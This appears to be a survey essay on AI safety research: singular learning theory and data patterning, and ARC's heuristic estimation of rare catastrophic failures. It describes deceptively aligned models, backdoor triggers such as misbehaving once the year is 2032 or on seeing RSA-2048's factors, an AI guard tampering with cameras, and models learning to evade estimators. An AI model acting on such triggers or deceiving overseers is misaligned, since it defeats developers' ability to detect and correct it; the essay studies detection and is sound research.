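|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | About equal |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 610 | Complex |

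The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. The odds go from roughly 90 to 1 for the simple solution about 500 data points before the crossover to roughly 90 to 1 for the complex one 500 points after it. The formula omits smaller terms that would move the crossover somewhat. Researchers call the switch a phase transition, and it is why the theory predicts that learning will proceed in stages.

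If two solutions have the same loss, only λ matters, and the odds in favour of the simpler one are n raised to the power of the difference in λ. This case is important for safety because a deceptively aligned model and an honest one could earn the same loss on the training data. If they did, more data of the same kind would only strengthen the preference for whichever has the lower λ, even if that is the deceptive one, and nobody has measured which one it is.

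An experiment with brackets shows how two networks can match in behaviour but differ inside. Researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. They left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could then get a perfect score by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. Some of the trained networks checked and others counted, and their behaviour differed only on the omitted strings. The researchers knew to test those strings, but a developer worried about a hidden disposition doesn't know which inputs would reveal it.

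### Estimating λ in language models

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained weights w*, let an algorithm wander among nearby settings, and record how much the loss rises on average:

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

Here β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and another parameter keeps it close to w*. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that a wider neighbourhood can lower λ but not raise it, so the estimate of λ depends on how far the sampler goes.

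Timaeus, a research group founded in October 2023 to apply the theory to AI safety, developed much of this method with researchers at the University of Melbourne and elsewhere. They found the training stages that Murfet cites in defence of the theory. They also estimated λ separately for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and saw the heads take on different roles during training. In a simple regression task, some networks first learned a general solution and later replaced it with one specialised to the training tasks. Timaeus explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

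By early 2025 Timaeus had scaled the estimator to models with billions of weights and reported that a few hundred samples often gave consistent results. But consistent estimates may still measure the wrong thing. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran the first test of whether this geometry agrees with an independently identified mechanism in a pre-trained language model. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, predicts the next closing bracket, using 154 checkpoints saved during its training. They identified 26 of the model's 144 components as a bracket-matching circuit by removing or altering parts of the network, and then measured the geometry of every component.

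The results were mixed. At the end of training, the estimates of λ ranked the components in a similar order to their importance, which the researchers measured by removing them (the correlation was 0.64). For brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. Changes in the curvature of the loss during training tracked changes in a component's importance, but largely because both followed a trend across the whole model.

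The standard sampler also moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When Ji and colleagues kept it close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depended almost entirely on that restriction. They replaced the sampler with draws that stayed inside a safe region and found that the loss there was almost purely quadratic. The Fisher information, an older measure of curvature, gave nearly the same answer as the full estimate.

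Their closest equivalent of λ kept rising with the setting that corresponds to β, so it did not settle on one value. Changes in it also barely correlated with the growing importance of the circuit's own components (0.09), although they correlated more with that of the other components (0.47). Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit grew stronger along directions that the data had already tightly constrained. A developer who watched only this count might therefore miss a mechanism that was growing stronger. The test covers one model and one artificial task, but it gives good reason to doubt that λ alone can reveal when a worrying structure forms.

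### Which data produced which structure?

λ is a single number and cannot tell a developer which training examples mattered. A susceptibility can, at least approximately. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to something like a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies it to networks by choosing a quantity φ that describes some part of the model, and asking how φ would change if the training data shifted slightly toward an example x:

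χ(x) = −Cov(φ, loss on x − average loss)

The covariance is over the sampled settings near the trained weights. For example, φ could be how much the loss rises when only one attention head varies. χ is then roughly the rate at which that head's λ changes with the data. If φ tends to be high in settings where the loss on x is low, giving x more weight in training should raise φ. Researchers can make this prediction without retraining the model.

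They can also group pieces of text that affect the model's components in similar ways. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found that a model separates text according to the patterns it has learned. About half of the groups found in a Pythia model with 14 million weights matched sparse autoencoder features from one with 70 million, so the two methods seem to detect some of the same things. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-weight language model. Researchers would still need to intervene on these candidates to check what they do.

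A training example's effect can also depend on when the model sees it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) predicted that the influence of one example on another could reverse sign during training and peak sharply at transitions between stages. A small model showed this as it learned a hierarchy of concepts, and in language models the changes in influence lined up with known stages. If this holds for large models, a developer who traces a bad habit using only the finished weights could blame the wrong data, because the examples that started the habit may have little influence on it by the end of training.

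### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turned the measurement around. If χ gives the change in structure (dμ) that follows from a small change in the data (dh), then its inverse gives the change in the data needed for a desired structure:

dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which picks out the smallest change in the data expected to have the desired effect.

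They first tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters and a well-known mechanism called the induction circuit. When a phrase begins to repeat, this circuit predicts that it will continue as it did before. The researchers found the tokens most closely connected with the circuit and multiplied their weight in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. The circuit barely formed with a weight of 0, and it formed sooner with higher weights. The prediction was correct but fairly easy to make, since a model that never learns from repeated phrases is unlikely to develop a mechanism for them.

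The bracket task was a better test. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find strings that would raise λ for one solution more than for the other. The strings that would most raise λ for nesting relative to counting were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. According to the theory, adding such strings would favour counting, even though they are almost correctly nested. Wang and Murfet replaced about 37,000 of the 200,000 training examples with strings of this kind and trained 100 new networks, all of which learned to count.

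Their attempt to favour nesting was less successful. The average score on the strings left out of training rose from 0.31 to 0.50. Nesting scores near 1 on these strings, and counting scores near 0. The researchers had chosen the new data to raise λ for the counting solution, but it lowered λ for both solutions, and by more for nesting. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for the theory, which covers very small changes.

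Even so, this is the program's most relevant result for alignment. The counting and nesting rules give every added string the same label, so the new data contained no evidence about which rule was right. The researchers still changed how the networks would behave on unfamiliar inputs by adding these strings.

### A practical test on reward models

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a more realistic problem. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, and a language model trained to score well learns to write that way. The researchers, now at Resolution, trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 pairs of better and worse answers, then tested it on RM-Bench, where the better answer is the more elaborate of the two in easy comparisons and the plainer in hard ones.

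They calculated how each training pair affected the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard comparisons, reweighted the pairs, and retrained the model. One version targeted those three losses, and another targeted fifteen, with separate losses for subjects such as mathematics and coding.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
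| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the hard comparisons but fell by almost as much on the easy ones. The model relied less on style, which was the aim, but did not become much better at judging answers of similar style. Reweighting the pairs by length worked far worse.

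The reweighting had one bad side effect. For questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Its accuracy on the easy comparisons of this type fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues examined the weights given to the training pairs and found that the method had sharply reduced the influence of 2,112 of them. In each of these pairs, the worse answer was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. Restoring the pairs to their normal weight removed about two thirds of the damage and kept the improvement on hard comparisons.

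This kind of finding could change a decision. The researchers linked a specific group of examples to a specific fault, changed the mix of training data, and confirmed the link by training again. But they had caused the fault themselves and had a good idea of where to look. A more convincing test would start with a fault whose cause was unknown.

Simpler methods can also improve a reward model's results on the hard comparisons. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features in the model's activations, has produced gains of up to 13.2 points without any retraining. Another reward model, with 8 billion weights, reached 93.5% after training on a much larger and more carefully curated collection of answers. Patterning, by comparison, needed about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to calculate the susceptibilities, plus a full training run for each new target.

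The amount of computation may be easier to justify because the weights carry over to other models. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain was only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different design. A developer could therefore do the heavy computation on a small model and apply the weights to a larger model in the same family.

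The evaluation was not fully independent, because both the targets and the main score came from RM-Bench, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The changes to the data were again much larger than the theory strictly covers. Some pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs, which made up 5.3% of the total with three targets and 18.1% with fifteen. They say the theory provided a useful direction, and that its success with changes this large is an experimental finding.

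### Reinforcement learning

Much of a language model's conduct comes from reinforcement learning, which Watanabe's original theory did not cover. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended it by replacing the loss with regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They proved that a similar formula holds:

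F ≈ nG + λ log n

G is the regret, and n is the number of attempts the learner has seen. The theorem requires that no attempt can get a reward higher than the best expected reward from its starting point. This condition holds when actions have fixed results and the network can represent an optimal strategy. It can fail when rewards are random, and language-model training often involves noisy grading.

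The researchers tested the prediction that learning happens in stages with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner, but otherwise it could be anywhere in the grid. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner while picking up any cheese on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the estimate of λ averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. It rose quickly at each transition while the regret fell.

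If training had stopped in the middle stage, the mouse would have seemed competent whenever the cheese was in the corner, but it would have been pursuing the corner. Elliott and colleagues argue that this could happen with more serious goals. By their formula, a misaligned strategy remains the more probable one as long as

Δλ > (n / log n) × ΔG

where Δλ is how much simpler it is than the aligned strategy and ΔG is how much more regret it has. They suggest that acquiring resources might be such a strategy, because it is useful in many environments and may be simpler to represent than a separate plan for each.

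The inequality explains how misalignment could survive training, but nobody can yet use it to judge a real model. That would require knowing λ and the regret for a strategy that training did not produce. The researchers could calculate regret exactly in the grid, which has only 14,520 states. A developer training a language model can't list every situation or work out how much reward the best possible response would get.

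### Does a theory of Bayesian learning apply?

The main objection to the program is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, while real networks are trained by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent starts from one setting and changes it in small steps that reduce the loss, so it may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. *Math for AI safety* acknowledges that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence with gradient descent a hypothesis supported by some evidence, and Elliott and colleagues describe it as an open problem.

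Defenders reply that researchers can apply the Bayesian theory locally. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the region around a trained network's weights as a small Bayesian model. This requires no assumption about how training reached those weights, and researchers can check the measurements by experiment. This is a good reply for susceptibilities, and the reward-model results support it.

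The evidence is much weaker for the claim that training will select the simpler solution. In the bracket task, both solutions had the same loss. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of just 1 in λ would make a Bayesian learner prefer the simpler solution by odds of 200,000 to 1, so it would settle on the simpler one almost every time unless the two were almost equally complex. Yet networks trained by gradient descent on the original data were divided between the two. The theory often predicted the direction in which new data would push them, but it didn't predict how many would end up with each solution, and a developer training one expensive model needs to know which solution that model has.

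Sharp stages may also be rare in large models. Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually and only partly, and the clearest stages come from small networks trained on simple tasks. A smooth average could hide many small transitions, and Timaeus found stages in small language models that were not visible in the loss. But if a large model goes through thousands of overlapping transitions, knowing that one has occurred won't help much. This matters less for patterning, which can work without sharp stages, as it did with the reward models.

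### What a developer could do with the results

Two kinds of result would change what a developer does during training. If researchers could show that certain data will make a model generalise in a certain way, the developer could change the data mix before paying for the full run. If they could show that a new structure had formed at a particular step, the developer could pause training, inspect the model, and return to an earlier checkpoint if necessary.

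The program is much closer to the first. Susceptibilities can connect training examples to their effects, and experiments have confirmed some of these connections. To be worth using, susceptibilities would have to reveal something missed by tools that need less compute, such as persona vectors, which can also be used to screen training data. They are probably most likely to do so when the problem lies in the mixture of data and no single example looks bad. Anthropic listed this kind of problem among the sources of misalignment that leave no trace in post-training data.

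For the second, researchers would need to know how often an alarm is false. An experiment could train a model to acquire a hidden goal, save checkpoints throughout, and ask researchers who don't know the schedule to say when the goal formed. They should also examine ordinary training runs to count how many harmless transitions look like the formation of a hidden goal. No such experiment seems to have been published.

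The compute required limits both uses. In the 3-million-weight model, measuring susceptibilities at one checkpoint took about three times as much compute as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to improve with size, because the compute needed for training rises roughly with the square of a model's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of examples rises only in proportion to it. One measurement on a model a thousand times larger would then take about 0.3% of the compute used to train it. Scoring all the training data in the induction experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training, and that ratio would not fall much with size, because the model has to process every example at each sampled setting of its weights. The researchers suggest training another model to predict the scores. Until that works, the method suits small post-training datasets better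 than the enormous ones used in pre-training.

Even an accurate and efficient method would leave developers with what Wang and Murfet call the specification problem. The theory may provide ways to control what a model learns, but someone still has to decide what it should learn. For style, a benchmark could define the target. For honesty, they suggest a condition such as "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". That condition looks wrong as it stands, since a model with no internal response to deception could not recognise a fraud or warn a user about one. A better target would distinguish understanding deception from being disposed to deceive, but finding the structures that separate the two is much the same problem that interpretability research has not solved.

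Singular learning theory is at stage 3 on the readiness scale. Susceptibilities and patterning have worked on small models, and on mid-sized reward models with a known bias. The claim that training selects solutions by their free energy is at stage 2, because the theorems assume a learner that no developer uses. At the start of 2025, Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months, but the published applications have not reached that scale. Reward models are probably the quickest route to stage 4. A frontier developer could calculate data weights on a small reward model, use them to retrain the reward model it relies on, and report whether a language model trained with the new reward model behaves better.

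## Could heuristic arguments put a number on failures too rare to test?

Suppose a model does something catastrophic in 1 of every 100 million queries. At a billion queries a day, it would do so ten times a day, but ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The developer would therefore need about 300 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100 million. A million tests without a failure would still be compatible with 3,000 failures a day.

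Testing is even less practical when a single failure would be unacceptable. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any failure during a model's deployment is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 times as many test queries as the model will ever receive from users.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate such probabilities from a model's weights. It can already do this for some networks with random weights, using far less computation than sampling. It has no comparable method for trained networks, and finds even tiny ones difficult.

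### The presumption of independence

A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, is a way to estimate a number from plausible but unproven assumptions. The main one, the presumption of independence, is that two quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a reason to think otherwise.

Mathematicians reason this way about pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about 1 in 191 values of n. But if n is odd then n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes bring it to about 1 in 145, which fits the actual counts well. Mathematicians could correct the first estimate by adding each relationship they noticed to the calculation.

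ARC applies the same reasoning to multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose that, over random inputs, one neuron's total z follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and spread σ. Its average output is then

average of max(0, z) = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ

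The formula gives the exact value with almost no computation, while sampling only approximates it. A single output has a variance of about 0.341σ², so reducing the standard error to 0.001σ takes about 341,000 draws.

The second layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normal and may be related to one another. For example, a neuron might subtract one such input from another, with σ = 1 for both. If the two are independent, their difference has mean 0 and a spread of 0.826. Treating it as normal gives an average output of 0.399 × 0.826, or 0.329. The correct average is 0.282, because the difference is not quite normal. If the two first-layer neurons have identical weights, their outputs always cancel and the correct average is 0.

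ARC's main method, cumulant propagation, reduces both kinds of error by tracking more cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means. Second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, which would reveal the identical neurons, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, approximates how each layer changes them, and takes the mean from the output's cumulants. Higher orders improve the estimate, but the computation required grows quickly. For a layer of 256 neurons, the table of second-order cumulants has 65,536 entries, and the third-order table has 16.8 million.

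### The matching sampling principle

Cumulant propagation is a mechanistic estimator, meaning that it estimates a network's behaviour from its weights without assuming that unseen outputs resemble seen ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how strict this is. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that researchers try. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate must be 100/2ⁿ, which counts the hundred observed outputs and leaves the prediction for all the others at 0. The estimate can be higher only if someone supplies a reason why the other outputs should also be 1.

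This looks perverse for an ordinary network, but it makes sense for a model that might behave well only when it is being tested.

In 2025, ARC proposed the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that mechanistic estimation can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network design, there should be an estimator G that works for any weights, given a suitable explanation of their structure. Its squared error should satisfy

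(G − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

and it should take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² samples. That is also the expected squared error of sampling with the same number of runs.

The explanation is a string of data that the estimator uses. It can be about as long as the list of weights, and no human has to understand it. To keep the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

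The argument for the principle is that if a simple prediction about a circuit is off by too much to be a coincidence, something in the circuit causes the error, and an explanation could describe that cause. For example, if a simple calculation predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time and the true figure is 49%, sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 draws. The argument is plausible but not a proof, and the principle also lacks a formal definition of "mechanistic".

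ARC hopes to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens when three conditions all hold, and the explanation shows that they are independent and that each has a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

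A developer also needs some way to find the explanation. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation alongside the network, using no more than about as much computation as the training itself. That could double the computing bill for a frontier model. The Alignment Research Center calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". That is fair if the method works, but a developer would want strong evidence that it does before spending the money.

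### Results on small and random networks

In ARC's first experiments on rare events, in 2024, black-box methods did better than ARC's own. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes the tests, which used transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. The harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was the model's top prediction for the next token being a particular one, such as "tree". Each method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs of the model, and had to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

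The best white-box method split each sample's final-layer activation into two parts and assumed the parts were independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 1,000 samples into a million synthetic ones. This did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this. For example, if a word that normally appears in 1 input in 1,000 appears in half of the test inputs, each failure on an input with that word counts as 1/500 of a failure.

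The white-box method used little of the network's structure because it covered only the last layer. ARC then turned to simpler problems that it could analyse mathematically. In 2025, it found a mechanistic algorithm that could compete with sampling at estimating how often a random input satisfies a whole set of random linear conditions. It extended the approach to random logical formulas and to a quantity called the permanent of a random matrix.

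The strongest results so far come from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They gave an algorithm the weights of a particular random network and asked for its average output over random inputs. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough accuracy, their best algorithm needs only about 1/n of the computation that sampling needs, where n is the width of the network. The proof covers neurons with polynomial responses, but the experiments used the usual kind that replace negative totals with zero. At a width of 256, the results were:

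| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling, for the same computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Smaller at first, but larger once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

They also tested rare events, by having the last step output 1 only when a neuron's total exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. That many samples would almost certainly include no such event, so sampling would give an estimate of zero. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

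That range comes close to the 1-in-100-million failure a developer might worry about, which is impressive. But these networks were untrained and had only four hidden layers.

Depth is also a problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. Going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply this bound by 512 when K is 3. ARC invited outsiders to improve its algorithms in a public contest. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it said it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

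In the first full phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method over sampling fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32. One entry used a mechanistic estimate to reduce the noise in a sampler, which improved its accuracy by a factor of about 2.4, so combining the approaches may be more useful than choosing between them. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

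The result counts against ARC's forecast more than against the matching sampling principle. The principle says only that a good algorithm exists, so it is hard to refute by failing to find one.

Depth may also matter less in large language models because they are so wide. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the same ratio of depth to width as a two-layer network of width 256. If the conjectured formula carried over to transformers, depth alone would not rule out the method, but GPT-3 was also trained, which is a larger difference than its depth.

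### From random weights to a trained model

ARC's 2026 account of its plan has five steps:

1. Watch the training and detect structure as it forms.
2. Turn that structure into an explanation that the estimator can use.
3. Describe the inputs that the model will face.
4. Estimate the probability of a catastrophe on those inputs.
5. Train the model further until the estimate is acceptably small.

Ordinary training adjusts a model only in response to the examples it is given. Training against an estimate of a failure's probability could, in principle, also make failures less likely when they are too rare to sample, and so prevent one that has never occurred in training.

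So far, ARC has shown that part of step 4 works for random networks and simple artificial inputs. Cumulant propagation works on these networks because the low-order cumulants carry most of the information, but training can make high-order ones matter just as much. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimator to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimator's accuracy guarantees weaken once the weights are no longer random. ARC has also made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final set of weights is trained.

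The proposed solution is to divide a trained network's weights into a structured part, which the explanation describes, and a remainder that the estimator can treat as random. ARC has not settled on a form for the explanation. One idea comes from AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without human examples. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce the whole network, but would take a very long time to run. ARC speculates that the explanation might be a series of such programs, each longer and faster than the last.

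ARC thinks it has to monitor a model's training because cryptography suggests that a finished network could hide its structure from any feasible analysis. If nobody monitored a model's training in this way, its developer would have no explanation to give the estimator. The same would be true of a new product built by further training such a model. For these developers, the method would mainly affect decisions about the next model they train from scratch.

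Real inputs are a separate difficulty, because an algorithm can't deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts by sampling because, deliberate poisoning aside, nothing has optimised the world's data to look good. Training has optimised the model that way, and might have taught it to deceive. ARC plans to fit a description of the inputs to real examples, then calculate mechanistically what the model does with such inputs. In simple cases, such as inputs from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, this uses the samples more efficiently than running each one through the model. ARC says it has spent very little time on more realistic cases.

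Someone also has to define a catastrophe precisely enough for a computer to recognise one. ARC provisionally assumes a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that examine each output carefully. The detector would not need to be fast enough for everyday use, because the estimator would analyse it together with the model. But a model smarter than the detector might produce a catastrophic output that looks fine to it. A more ambitious definition would score whole outcomes by how good the user would eventually judge them to be, without rewarding the model for manipulating that judgment. According to the 2026 account, this is the most neglected part of the agenda.

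### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), he gives an example of how an estimate can be wrong if it assumes independence. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with a probability of 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on how people write prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about that.

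ARC's usual reply was that the estimate only has to reflect what the model itself knows. If a scheming model expects an opportunity to arise, that expectation must be somewhere in its weights. Matolcsi accepts that this is reasonable, but says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what it means for a model to "know" a probability in the relevant sense. He also points out that a model may not know how often some prompt will trigger random misbehaviour, so this standard would help little with more mundane failures.

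Hilton has conceded that regularities in the world are a problem, and they also make deception harder to rule out. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data. If an explanation is allowed to include that as a brute fact, it might also include the assumption that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which could leave deception undetected.

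ARC gave a clearer answer in 2026. It now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation and to take only facts about the data as given, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a procedure that favors simple facts would look for something simpler. This is a good answer in principle, but testing it would first require explaining trained networks in purely computational settings, which ARC hasn't yet done.

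Matolcsi also doubts that developers could choose the right inputs. Suppose a model plans to misbehave once it believes that the year is 2032. A developer could give it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model would probably notice inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomising the details that the developer can't guess, such as the name of the president. The resulting distribution might include a newspaper that would convince the model. Without finding that newspaper, the estimator could use the fact that the model checks three details separately to calculate the chance that all three checks succeed at once. Matolcsi thinks that describing a realistic distribution of this kind would be extremely hard.

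An old example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, is harder to handle. A model behaves perfectly until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be very hard to factor. The model can instantly check whether a given number is a factor, but nobody can find a factor to test it with. If the test inputs contained random primes of the right size, the chance of including a correct factor would be less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe could be so small that any developer would treat it as zero, and training the model to reduce that probability would probably not change it either.

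Hilton notes that an estimator might accept a distribution only described to it, such as all inputs that solve a particular cryptographic puzzle. This would help with the RSA-2048 trigger if the developer thought of it, but a scheming model could choose another. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated method.

His greatest worry was that low-probability estimation might not work at all. He asked how anyone could calculate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". The text could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways. When he wrote, ARC's published evidence was mainly the 2024 experiments and a mathematical result in a toy setting. The 2026 work answers his objection for random networks, but not for trained language models like the one in his example.

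### Detecting good results achieved for the wrong reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection could in principle avoid the need to guess the trigger, because it would check each action when the model takes it. ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. In a trusted set of examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If the AI later steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras, the cameras still show a diamond, but for a different reason. A detector that had an explanation of the trusted examples could detect the difference and block the action.

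In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi argues that harmless novelty would also set off the alarm. If a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI defends the vault with its own, the diamond stays in place because of events that never occurred in the examples. A broader definition of "the usual reason" would allow this, but might also allow betrayal. A scheming model behaves well in training to gain power, and it may later betray its developers for the same reason.

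ARC proposes telling an honest guard from a tamperer by deleting half of the guard's actions and comparing what the cameras show. If the guard is honest, the thief may succeed, but all the cameras will show that the diamond is gone. If the guard is a tamperer, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault, so a mismatch would suggest tampering. But if the thief attacks the cameras, deleting half of an honest guard's defences could produce the same mismatch, and the method would misclassify the guard as a tamperer. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no solution to this.

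By 2026, ARC listed anomaly detection as optional and had mostly put it aside. ARC concedes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some ARC researchers remain optimistic, but developers have nothing to test yet.

### Forecasting from the failures that do appear

A developer can also try to forecast rare behaviour from a model's outputs alone. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that a model responds to each query in a test set with a particular bad behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. The researchers fit this trend and extend it to larger numbers of queries, much as engineers use records of past floods to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood.

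Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. At that ratio, a million test queries could support a forecast for a billion, which is one day of use in the opening example.

ARC's rules forbid this kind of inference because it assumes that the unseen queries continue a pattern in the seen ones. That assumption is often reasonable. If a model has a slight tendency to help with a dangerous request, some unusual wording will probably strengthen that tendency, and the sample will include weaker versions of the same failure. But a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave might have no tendency to do so on any query from 2026, so the sample would contain no trend to extrapolate.

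Extrapolation is clearly the better choice for a developer who must decide now whether to release a model, because it works on models that are already trained. Importance sampling can also help if the developer has some idea which inputs are dangerous. ARC's approach would be worth the much greater effort mainly for failures with a sharp trigger, which the other two methods are unlikely to find.

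### What estimate would change a release?

Suppose a model will answer a billion queries a day for 100 days, and its developer will release it only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%, the threshold in the earlier example. If failures are independent, the failure rate must be below about 1 in 10 trillion queries. A rough estimate of that rate would be enough. If the estimate were 1 in 10 billion, the developer should expect about ten catastrophes and hold the model back. Holding it back would still be right if the estimate were ten times too high.

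A low estimate is not enough by itself to justify a release. Failures might not be independent, because a trigger such as a date could affect every conversation at once. A rate calculated for this year's inputs would then be a poor guide to the failure rate in 2032. The developer would need estimates for a range of possible future inputs, and evidence that the estimator is accurate on trained models.

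As with probe scores, a model trained against the estimate might learn to evade it. Matolcsi thinks even a rough estimate could be useful as a training signal, but a developer who used it that way would need separate evidence that the model is safe before releasing it.

Researchers could test an estimator on small models trained to misbehave only when four unrelated features appear together, each present in 1% of inputs. If the training worked as intended, the true failure rate would be 1 in 100 million. A second team, given the training record but not the trigger, would estimate the rate for these models and for others without a trigger, using a budget of perhaps 100,000 runs. If a mechanistic estimator did this well and importance sampling did not, that would be good evidence that the mechanistic estimator could find failures that black-box tests miss.

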